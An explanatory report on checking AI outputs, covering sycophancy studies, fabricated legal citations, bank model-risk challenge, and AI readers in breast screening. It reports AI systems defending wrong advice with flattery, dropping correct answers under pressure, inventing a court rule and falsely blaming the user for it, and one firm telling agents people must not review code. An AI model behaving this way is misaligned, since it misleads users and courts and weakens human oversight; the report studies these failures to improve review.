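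Radiologists who opened a preview of about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the software's positive findings 91% of the time, compared with 81% both for those who rarely opened one and for those who opened nearly half. How closely radiologists looked at the alerts therefore doesn't settle whether the fall in rejections was a good thing. Full checks on a random sample of accepted findings would show this much more directly.

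### Letting the AI decide some cases alone

If nobody can review everything carefully, a department can either have people skim the less suspicious cases or let the AI decide them. Skimming may do more harm, even though it sounds safer. In the earlier worked example, reviewers accepted 60% of wrong outputs and rejected 5% of right ones. If reviewers did the same with the 900 unflagged outputs, 20 of which are wrong, they would correct 8 errors but turn 44 right answers into wrong ones. That would leave 56 errors, compared with 20 if the AI decided alone.

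Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, turn this idea into a general rule. Suppose an AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, and its probabilities are accurate. Someone who always accepts the more likely answer will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people get right when they see *x* and decide for themselves. Wherever *V*(*x*) is lower than max(*x*, 1 − *x*), human review reduces accuracy and the AI should decide alone. For example, if people get 88% right when the AI is 95% sure, human review lowers accuracy on those cases by 7 percentage points.

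Agarwal and colleagues measured *V* in an online experiment in which people checked facts with help from GPT-4o. People did worse than the AI when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's probability, although withholding that probability made almost no difference. When people had to decide every case, a three-level signal like a traffic light helped about as much as the exact probability. The researchers then tested five policies in a second experiment, and each came within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy they had predicted. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still give people some cases, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide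 everything.

Some software teams already work this way. According to *Level Up!*, the company StrongDM tells its AI agents that people must not review the code.

The fact-checkers were online participants with no special expertise, whereas a doctor who can examine the patient has more to add. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which language models often don't give, and it treats every mistake as equally harmful. In the worked example, skimming the 900 cases would be worthwhile if each error that reviewers caught did more than 5.5 times as much harm as each one they introduced. That could well be true of bleeds in the skull, where a false alarm may mean only a second scan, but it is unlikely for routine letters.

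## Testing an output that has been challenged

When a reviewer doubts an output, or a trigger has flagged it for a full check, the quickest test is to ask the AI whether it is sure. The reply helps only if the AI is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose an AI has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 900 of them correctly, and a reviewer asks whether it is sure of each answer. The table compares three AIs that respond differently.

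| Response to doubt | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers dropped | Share of dropped answers that were wrong | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely changes (5% of each) | 45 | 5 | 10% | 90% |
| Often gives way (40% of each) | 360 | 40 | 10% | 90% |
| Often reworks the problem (6% of right, 57% of wrong) | 54 | 57 | 51% | 95% |

Although the first two AIs behave in opposite ways, a reviewer learns nothing from either, because the chance that an answer was right is still 90% whether they keep it or drop it. The third AI's rates come from an arithmetic test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). Its replies are more informative, but about half of the answers it drops were right, and a reviewer who accepted every change would gain only three correct answers in 1,000. When an AI is accurate, it has few wrong answers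 to correct, so even a slight tendency to abandon right ones cancels most of the benefit.

### A model that argued back

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of what happens when professionals press an AI to justify its answers. In the study, 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

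The harder consultants challenged GPT-4's recommendations, the more intensely its replies defended them, even when they were wrong. At first, the replies gave more statistics in support of the recommendation. If the consultants persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, they used a wider mix of appeals to the model's credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. One reply included an apology for the confusion, then a suggestion that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

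GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the study may be a poor guide to how today's models behave. Stephen Downes makes this criticism and also doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, sticking to a recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the extra material was weak evidence in any case. An apology has no bearing on which brand to buy, and statistics added only after someone objects may have played no part in the original conclusion. A consultant who treats each new paragraph as further support will become more confident without checking anything.

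Longer conversations with a language model don't seem to make up for the difficulty of hard questions. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an older experiment in which people could question a model before answering multiple-choice questions. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Harder questions probably prompted more messages, so this doesn't show that the conversation did any harm.

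### Models that give way

Huang and Zhang tested for the opposite failure in eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models read 240 short first-person stories and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Huang and Zhang then replayed each conversation with one more line from the user, asked for the verdict again, and compared it with the verdict from a replay without that line. Some of the added lines stated the opposite view, and others expressed doubt without offering an alternative.

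| Model | Extra changed verdicts after a fairly confident contrary opinion | Extra changed verdicts after mild doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts in response to either a contrary opinion or an expression of doubt. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to a contrary opinion was almost unrelated to susceptibility to doubt, so a team can't assume that an assistant that withstands one will withstand the other. The models also changed their verdicts much more often on questions that were difficult for them. The share of verdicts changed by a contrary opinion was about 40 percentage points higher when a model's own repeated answers were close to evenly split than when they always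 agreed. Reviewers probably question outputs most often in borderline cases, where models are easiest to sway.

The moral questions had no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict wasn't necessarily a mistake. For six of the models, Huang and Zhang ran a similar test with arithmetic. When users challenged it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% for four of the six civil kinds of pushback, and 85–94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any working, and when a user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. New working in the reply is therefore better evidence than the change of answer itself. (Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before they replied. A product that works through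 the problem first may recalculate more often.)

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a less encouraging pattern in smaller open models, which an organisation can run on its own computers. When a user said only "I think that's wrong", the models dropped some right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones. They changed their answers far more often when the user supplied one, whether or not it was correct. Tran examined 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Asking several more times corrected two of them, while telling the model the correct answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. This is little help to a reviewer who doesn't know the correct answer, and if the reviewer suggests one, the model may just repeat it.

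### How both failures can occur

An AI may be following the user's lead both when it defends a bad recommendation and when it drops a good answer. The consultants often asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its advice, which is a request for more arguments. Huang and Zhang's users stated an opinion or a doubt, and a model could satisfy them by changing its verdict.

A model's reply to a challenge also depends on how much reasoning its earlier answer included. GPT-4 had already written an analysis to build on, whereas a bare verdict gives a model less to continue. In the arithmetic test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to drop a right answer under pressure if the conversation contained the full working for it. Including working with one corrupted step also made the model less likely to drop a wrong answer when it was challenged. A long explanation can therefore make it harder to correct an error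 by questioning the model.

This account is plausible but unproven, because the consultants used only one model, which was older than any in the newer tests. Under developers' norms, models should change their position only for good reasons, but a user can't tell from the final answer whether the model did so.

### What to ask instead

A better approach is to have the AI solve the problem again without access to its first answer. The reviewer opens a new chat, supplies the original material and asks the question neutrally, without mentioning the first answer or their suspicion. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the case needs a proper check.

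If the two answers match, the reviewer has learned less than if they differ. In Tran's experiment, a fresh chat repaired none of the 81 persistent errors. Those errors had already survived one repeat, so a fresh chat would probably fix a larger share of errors in general, but some evidently come back every time. A reviewer who wants the AI to assess an earlier argument should also avoid saying who wrote it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arguments against answers they had got right. The models dropped those answers about 7 percentage points more often when told that the argument was their own.

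It also helps to ask the AI what would show that its answer is wrong, and where to look. If a contract summary gives a two-year term, the AI might reply that the summary is wrong if any clause allows either party to leave early, and the reviewer can then search the contract for one. But the AI may suggest the wrong things to check. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write six research questions for each of its own answers. For the answers that were wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert find the truth, and participants who received the questions did no better than those who didn't. Asking the AI what to check will work best for reviewers who know the field well enough to add their own questions.

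Supplying the missing evidence works better than arguing. When Tran gave models a retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer, they repaired 67–76% of their persistent errors. When the sentence didn't contain the answer, they repaired at most 16%. Such sentences also made some models abandon up to 70% of their right answers. Pasting in a loosely related document may therefore be worse than pasting in nothing.

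### Checks outside the conversation

The other option is to leave the chat and test the output against something the AI's replies can't change. The table compares five ways to do this, with rough estimates of their cost.

| Check | What it can catch | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the cited source | Invented sources, false quotations, misread passages | Minutes for one passage, longer for a whole judgment | Errors in the source, or a better source that the AI left out |
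| Recalculating | Slips in arithmetic, totals that don't match | Minutes if the figures are at hand | Wrong figures or the wrong formula |
| A colleague who hasn't seen the output | Poor judgement, missed issues | About as long as doing the work again | Mistakes that people and AI both make |
| A second model as critic | Gaps, contradictions, neglected alternatives | Seconds, plus time to check its objections | Errors that the models share |
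| A formal proof checker | Any invalid step in a proof | Often hours, mostly to state the claim precisely | A correct proof of the wrong statement |

People can check an AI's answer against sources and still fail to catch its errors. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong. After about 16 hours of research each, they got 73–74% of the questions right, no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

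The research had some value, since participants moved more strongly towards GPT-4's right answers than towards its wrong ones. But many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. A surgeon checking a claim about surgery would know better where to look, but could make the same mistake when short of time. Checkers can avoid it by deciding beforehand what statement they need to find in a source for the answer to stand, and treating the answer as unsupported until someone finds it.

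Recalculating is more dependable because it gives a clear match or mismatch. It works best when the reviewer takes the figures from the original records. If the reviewer copies them from the AI's summary, any error in the summary will carry over and the results will still match.

A colleague should answer the question before seeing the AI's output, because agreeing out of deference adds no evidence. The colleague also shouldn't use the same AI, which may repeat the error under a person's name. Because getting an independent answer is the most expensive way to review routine work, it makes most sense for questions of judgement that no source or calculation can settle.

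### AI critics and devil's advocates

Walsh reports that the consultants' study recommends "judge agents", AI systems that criticise the output of other AI systems. An AI critic can read a long report in seconds and may notice a contradiction that a tired reviewer would miss. A critic assigned to play devil's advocate, however, has to argue against the output even when it is right, which is a problem.

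Nikeghbal and colleagues measured how damaging such arguments can be. They had models write a case for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then showed it to a model that had answered correctly. The seven models dropped between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, with GPT-5.1 dropping 23.4%. Suppose a firm has 1,000 AI answers, of which 900 are right. It has a devil's advocate attack each one, then lets a model that drops right answers at GPT-5.1's rate decide. The firm will lose about 210 right answers, so it will be worse off even if the procedure corrects all 100 wrong ones.

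The damage in practice would probably be smaller, because Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and took the arguments from models instructed to defend a wrong option. A critic that is allowed to report "no objection" will do less harm. It also helps to ignore any objection that doesn't name a passage, figure or step that a person can look up, since the models were responding to arguments that sounded good.

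Showing the arguments for both sides to a person instead of a model has had modest results. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered hard questions with help from GPT-3.5. Those who also saw an argument for each option got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who didn't. GPT-3.5 alone got 75%. The experiment used an old model and a single exchange of arguments, and a longer debate might work better.

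An AI critic may also make the same errors as the model it reviews, and it can't confirm that a source exists without access to records. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases the brief cited, 14 did not exist. After he made more false citations in later filings, the judge entered judgment against his client, and the lawyer had to pay nearly $40,000 in fees and costs.

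### What a proof checker leaves open

A formal proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The result depends only on whether each step follows from the earlier ones, not on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. A proof checker can check mathematics and some properties of software, but not judgments such as whether an essay deserves a B.

The weakness of a formal proof is that the statement it proves may leave out something important. Suppose a tax office wants to check that its new software calculates a tax correctly, and an AI proves that the software never charges anyone more than 40% of their income. The checker accepts the proof, but a program that charged everybody nothing would also pass. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the software calculates the tax correctly. AI can translate a requirement into formal language,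 but somebody who understands the tax still has to read the translation and consider how a program could satisfy it and still be wrong. The main advantage of the method is that this takes less time than reading the whole proof.

### An invented rule in a letter to the court

Lawyers work with sources that anyone can look up, and courts publish accounts of what went wrong when nobody checked them. Judge Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, EWHC 1199 (Ch), describes one such failure in unusual detail. The law firm Pinsent Masons had asked the High Court in London to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to new office-holders and to release him from liability. The judge asked what power the court had to order release in the liquidations. The firm replied that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules gave an express power, and set out what it presented as the rule's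 text. The real rule 12.37(5) concerns who may apply for a transfer and doesn't mention release.

A junior solicitor had taken the quoted rule from the firm's AI. The solicitor twice asked the AI exactly what the rule said. Both times it gave the same invented words and advised checking the official legislation website. The AI then failed to retrieve the rule, and when the solicitor asked where the quotation had come from, it replied that the solicitor had supplied it. The solicitor removed the quotation marks and sent the letter to the court.

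Repeating the question showed only that the AI was consistent. The useful part of its replies was the warning, and there is no sign that the solicitor acted on it. Two senior colleagues then approved the letter without checking the rule. The partner assumed the quotation was accurate, and the senior associate only skimmed the letter because the partner had already checked it. Neither knew that the junior had used AI. Anyone could have compared the text with the website in a few minutes, as the judge did.

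After the court pointed out that the words didn't exist, the AI, when questioned, attributed them to a different paragraph of the same rule. The solicitor then pasted in the whole rule, and the AI correctly replied that the wording appeared nowhere in it and recommended a frank admission. The solicitor instead asked it to add a reason for having cited the rule, and it did. That draft became the basis of a second misleading letter.

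### Fabricated citations in figures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such errors. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that it held about 712 cases in December 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most cases involve people without a lawyer, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

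The quarterly count of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't consider the total very large. He may be right, but the latest figures could still rise, because he seems to be adding older decisions as he finds them. The database has grown by about 1,620 cases since the earlier report, and the 2026 quarters account for only 1,390 of them.

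A fall in the count also doesn't prove an equal fall in errors. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and some kinds of error are much easier to notice than others. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

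Suppose courts and opponents notice 90% of invented cases but only 30% of misrepresented ones. Then 53 invented cases on record would mean about 59 in the filings, and 26 misrepresentations on record would mean about 87. Misrepresentation would be the more common error, even though it appears about half as often in the record. Nobody knows the true detection rates, but they would have to be fairly similar for the record to show the two errors in their true proportions.

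### Why a real case can be harder to catch

The first step in testing a draft brief with 60 citations, like the one in New York, is to check that the cases exist. Hicks describes a free lookup service, run by the US non-profit Free Law Project, that matches citations against more than 18 million in its records. If each lookup takes two minutes by hand, the whole brief takes two hours, but software can check all the citations at once. No database is complete, so a citation the service can't find may still be real, but the lawyer should remove it unless the case turns up elsewhere. This check would have exposed the 14 invented cases in the New York brief.

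The other 46 citations would pass, but somebody has to read those cases to find out whether they support the brief. At 15 minutes each, that takes eleven and a half hours, nearly six times as long as the lookups. Searching for the exact words of each quotation is much quicker and will expose false ones, but it doesn't work for paraphrases.

A misrepresented case also looks right at every earlier stage, because the name is genuine, the link opens, and the judgment probably concerns the same area of law. Unlike an invented case, it gives the lawyer a real judgment to read, which can be falsely reassuring. A lawyer who skims it may find the exact phrase the brief uses and stop reading, but the phrase could come from the losing side's argument, a dissenting judge, or a passage about a different kind of contract. The lawyer has to find the sentence in which the court decides the point and compare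 the facts.

The invented text in Cork v Smith falls between the two, because the rule number was real. A tool that checked only whether rule 12.37(5) exists would have missed the invented text. Assistants that retrieve real documents before answering can also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools of this kind gave hallucinated answers 17–33% of the time. Newer tools are probably better, but they can still misdescribe a real case they retrieve.

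Even when every description is accurate, a later court may have overturned the decision. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case, can reveal this. The argument may also be irrelevant or harmful to the client. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a filing that the judge believes a chatbot wrote. It stated the law correctly throughout, but none of that law was relevant to the case. Hicks notes that even the strongest models sometimes concede points the client didn't need to give up, and only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

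A lawyer who can't read all 46 cases cited in the brief should start with the ones essential to the argument. But if any citation turns out to be invented, checking only some of them is not enough, because whoever prepared the brief evidently didn't open the sources.

The correction needs checking too, because removing the quotation marks from an invented quotation helps only if the remaining sentence is true. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents pointed out invented quotations in his side's brief. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The junior solicitor in London had similarly removed the quotation marks around a rule that didn't exist. Judge Mullen wrote that if Pinsent Masons had plainly explained where its text came from and apologised, the court might only have needed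 to make sure that the firm's clients didn't bear the cost.

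## Settling the disagreement inside the organisation

Looking something up settles many disputes, as it would have for the invented rule in the letter to the High Court. Disputes over a scan are harder to settle because there is no reference to consult. A radiologist may see a faint bright line that the detector didn't mark, look again, and still think it is blood. Somebody then has to decide which reading goes into the report before a doctor acts on it.

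Several institutions have had procedures for such conflicts for years, but the procedures differ in how much they depend on someone's willingness to object. Breast screening programmes automatically send conflicting readings to arbitration, while the procedures used in cockpits and operating theatres start only when somebody speaks up.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a bad week. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risks of relying on such models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed.

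In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The challengers should be separate from the people who built the model, and their pay should reward good criticism. They need the technical skill to find a flaw, and enough rank or support from senior managers that someone acts on it. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

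1. Before the bank uses a model, staff who neither built it nor have a stake in it test it.
2. They report what they find, and can take it to more senior people if the developers or users disagree.
3. If the flaws are serious, the bank rejects the model or allows it only under tight limits until someone fixes it. Risk-control staff have the authority to restrict its use.
4. Those staff may grant a temporary exception, for example with a deadline for finishing the tests.
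5. Once the model is in use, the bank records why experts override it and tracks how the overrides turn out.
6. Internal auditors check that the challenges really take place.

Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, are often a sign that the model needs rebuilding. A hospital could use its own overrides to judge whether its model needs rebuilding.

The regulators also warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that favour them. JPMorgan provided an example within a year, when its investment office adopted a new model in January 2012 that roughly halved the reported risk of its trading. The bank's own investigation later found that the reviewers had approved the model under pressure from that office, which they evidently lacked the influence to resist. It also found that the model's spreadsheets contained a calculation error that understated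 risk. The trading losses, which had other causes too, exceeded $6 billion.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter dated 17 April, replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still describes effective challenge as the work of people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It lists independence where SR 11-7 listed incentives, and it omits the earlier passages on pay and on tracking overrides. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

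The new guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a model that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that drafts the loan officer's memo. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners that covers the excluded systems but creates no new requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that examiners may consider whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records good enough to reconstruct an AI's significant actions and having procedures for suspending it.

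The regulators based effective challenge on supervisory experience, and neither version of the guidance includes data showing that it reduces losses. The guidance also mostly concerns whole models, which validators can study before anyone relies on them, whereas a radiologist may have minutes to dispute one output. The authority to restrict a tool and the habit of tracking overrides are the parts most worth adopting.

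### Challenging a captain or a surgeon

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. By then, airlines had begun training junior pilots to speak up, often through graded assertion, in which the speaker becomes more direct if the other person doesn't respond. One version, by the pilot and psychologist Robert Besco, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning.

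A trainee radiologist whose superior has accepted a detector's "no bleed" result could use the same steps. The trainee might first ask whether the superior has seen the bright line on a particular slice, then say that it looks like blood and that the patient may be about to get a clot-dissolving drug. If that doesn't work, the trainee asks the superior not to sign until someone else has looked. Finally, the trainee calls the emergency physician and asks them to delay the drug.

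The two-challenge rule limits how long a disagreement can go on. In aviation, a pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges takes over the controls. TeamSTEPPS, a US government training programme for health care, teaches a milder form. A team member who gets no proper answer raises the concern again, and the person challenged must acknowledge it. If the problem remains, the team member takes stronger action or goes to a supervisor.

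Evaluations suggest that training changes behaviour in some settings, but the results are inconsistent. May Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to 40 trainee anaesthetists between two simulated operations, and the trainees challenged their superiors better in the second. Some of the improvement could have come from practice. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists and found that a similar workshop made no detectable difference to whether they spoke up.

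Evidence about actual harm is scarcer. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of aircrew training in 2001. Crews generally liked the training and often behaved differently afterwards, but the review couldn't establish that it prevented accidents. In a 2010 study of US veterans' hospitals by Julia Neily and colleagues, surgical death rates fell by 18% at 74 hospitals where surgical teams had learned to challenge each other, and by 7% at 34 that had not yet had the training. But the hospitals weren't randomised, and the teams also learned to use checklists and briefings, so the results don't show how much the challenges contributed.

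These rules are for disagreements between people, and are useful when a colleague has adopted the AI's answer. Repeating an objection to the AI itself reveals little, since many models either change their answer or produce a defence of it, regardless of who is right. "The software agrees with me" doesn't address a concern about a particular slice, so it shouldn't count as a response under the two-challenge rule.

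### Arbitration in breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* describes the usual steps. The first reader decides alone whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second reader then decides, and may look at the first reader's opinion. If both say no, she isn't recalled. If they disagree, another radiologist or a small group makes the final decision, so neither reader has to confront the other. Some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall.

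Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested replacing the second reader with an AI. They took past mammograms of 45,602 women at two London centres and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it. They followed the women for over three years, so they also knew about interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screenings, and cancers found at the next round. The table shows how many women at least one reader had flagged, and how many the arbitrators then recalled.

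| | Two human readers | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers: flagged, then recalled | 15.4%, then 5.9% | 32.4%, then 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers: flagged, then recalled | 12.8%, then 5.5% | 34.0%, then 8.1% |
| Women without cancer: flagged, then recalled | 8.7%, then 3.5% | 11.8%, then 3.2% |

The AI helped flag many cancers years early, but the arbitrators dismissed most of them. They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They still sorted the cases well. With the AI as second reader, they spared about 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall and dismissed about 117 cancers, so around 3% of the women they dismissed had cancer, compared with 20% of those they recalled.

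Some of the dismissals were also easier to defend than they look. Expert readers had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had failed to mark it correctly in 36 of those cases. The AI was right to flag these women, but the arbitrators would have found little at the spots it marked. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still dismissed the flag. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms for comparison, versus half of all the cases arbitrated with the AI, so older images that looked the same may have wrongly reassured the arbitrators.

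Using the AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time would still have fallen by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD gave the AI a different role. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results, and any scan with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Karin Dembrower and colleagues later reported that these meetings recalled about 5% of women flagged only by the AI and 14% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3% of those flagged by a radiologist.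 Per flag, the meetings therefore recalled about a third as many women for the AI as for a single radiologist but found about twice as many cancers, which suggests that the panels trusted a lone colleague too much, the AI too little, or both.

A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covers disagreements between radiologists and AI in both directions. When a radiologist had read a scan as normal and the AI found it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 examinations, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses (19%). They also sent 8,032 examinations that the AI had labelled normal to a consensus conference, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses (0.2%). Challenging the AI's "normal" label took far more work per cancer found than reconsidering a scan after an alert, but it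 gave 20 women a diagnosis they might otherwise have had to wait for.

The largest randomised trial, MASAI, gave the AI no vote. It assigned 105,915 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI sent most scans to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists its assessment. Under the trial's registered plan, readers were also to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores by default, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

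*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that reading workload fell by 44%. These results are strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but the trial provides little evidence about how best to arbitrate, because each radiologist who disagreed with the AI's score settled the matter privately.

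### Whether to hide which reading is the AI's

If arbitrators treat an AI's finding differently from a colleague's, the obvious remedy is to hide the source. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found a reason for caution. Four radiologists each reviewed mammograms of 220 women, with marks already made by either an AI or another radiologist. For a random half of the cases, they knew which. They corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they didn't. (The abstract presents this as the effect of revealing that the reader was an AI, but the comparison seems to pool AI and human first readers.)

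Knowing the source of a reading can help because readers make different kinds of mistake. This AI often marked harmless calcium deposits, so a reviewer who knew a mark came from the AI had reason to consider that explanation. But familiarity with the AI's mistakes can also lead reviewers to dismiss its correct findings. The reviewers dismissed 13 correct cancer findings, apparently all the AI's. Overall, they changed 281 of 1,760 first readings, and 213 of those changes (76%) were right.

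The experiment tested second readers and included far more cancers than ordinary screening, so the result may not apply to arbitration. It still suggests that a third reader should first decide without knowing the source, then learn it and be allowed to reconsider. If the department records both decisions, it can find out whether knowing the source helps its own readers.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

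An organisation could also appoint someone to argue against the AI. In two papers published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with someone assigned to argue the same position. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

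Assigned dissent may still be better than none. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. A manager can also appoint a devil's advocate whenever one is needed, whereas there may be no one who sincerely disagrees when the AI is wrong.

The bigger problem arises when the role becomes permanent. An advocate who objects to all 200 outputs in the earlier worked example will be right about 20 of them, or 10%. This is the same as the AI's error rate, so the objections don't help colleagues identify which outputs are wrong. The reviewers in that example rejected only 17 outputs, and 8 of those were wrong (47%), so their disagreement was worth investigating. Colleagues will reasonably learn to ignore a permanent advocate, but the minutes will still record that a challenge took place. AI critics instructed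 to object every time have the same weakness.

Even a sincere dissenter can come to be treated as a devil's advocate. James Thomson, a former White House official, wrote in 1968 that this happened to George Ball, who opposed escalating the war in Vietnam. Ball's colleagues invited him to speak from time to time, everyone felt that the other side had been heard, and the escalation continued.

Screening programmes avoid much of this by asking the arbitrator to examine the scan and report what they see. The arbitrator isn't told to oppose the AI or the first reader, so any disagreement is sincere.

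### A procedure for an imaging department

The following procedure combines these parts for a hospital that uses AI to detect bleeding on head scans. The time limits are suggestions, and no trial has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. **Grounds.** If a radiologist has seen the detector's result, looked again and still disagrees, the software opens a challenge automatically. The radiologist picks a ground: a finding on a named slice, information the detector lacked, a type of scan outside its tested range, a known recurring error, or "looks wrong to me". Trainees, technicians and the treating doctor can also open one.
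2. **Third reader.** A radiologist who hasn't seen the scan gets it with the patient's history and gives a reading. The software then shows the two conflicting readings as A and B, in random order and with identical marks. The third reader decides, learns which reading is the detector's, and may revise the decision. The final version goes into the report.
3. **Time limit.** The third reader has 10 minutes if treatment is waiting, four hours for other patients in the hospital, and two working days for everyone else.
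4. **Default.** If time runs out, the reading that would be more dangerous to ignore stands provisionally. The report states that it is in dispute, and someone telephones the treating doctor.
5. **Records.** The department keeps the same record whoever wins: both readings, the ground, the third reader's decisions with one checkable reason, and what later turned out to be true.
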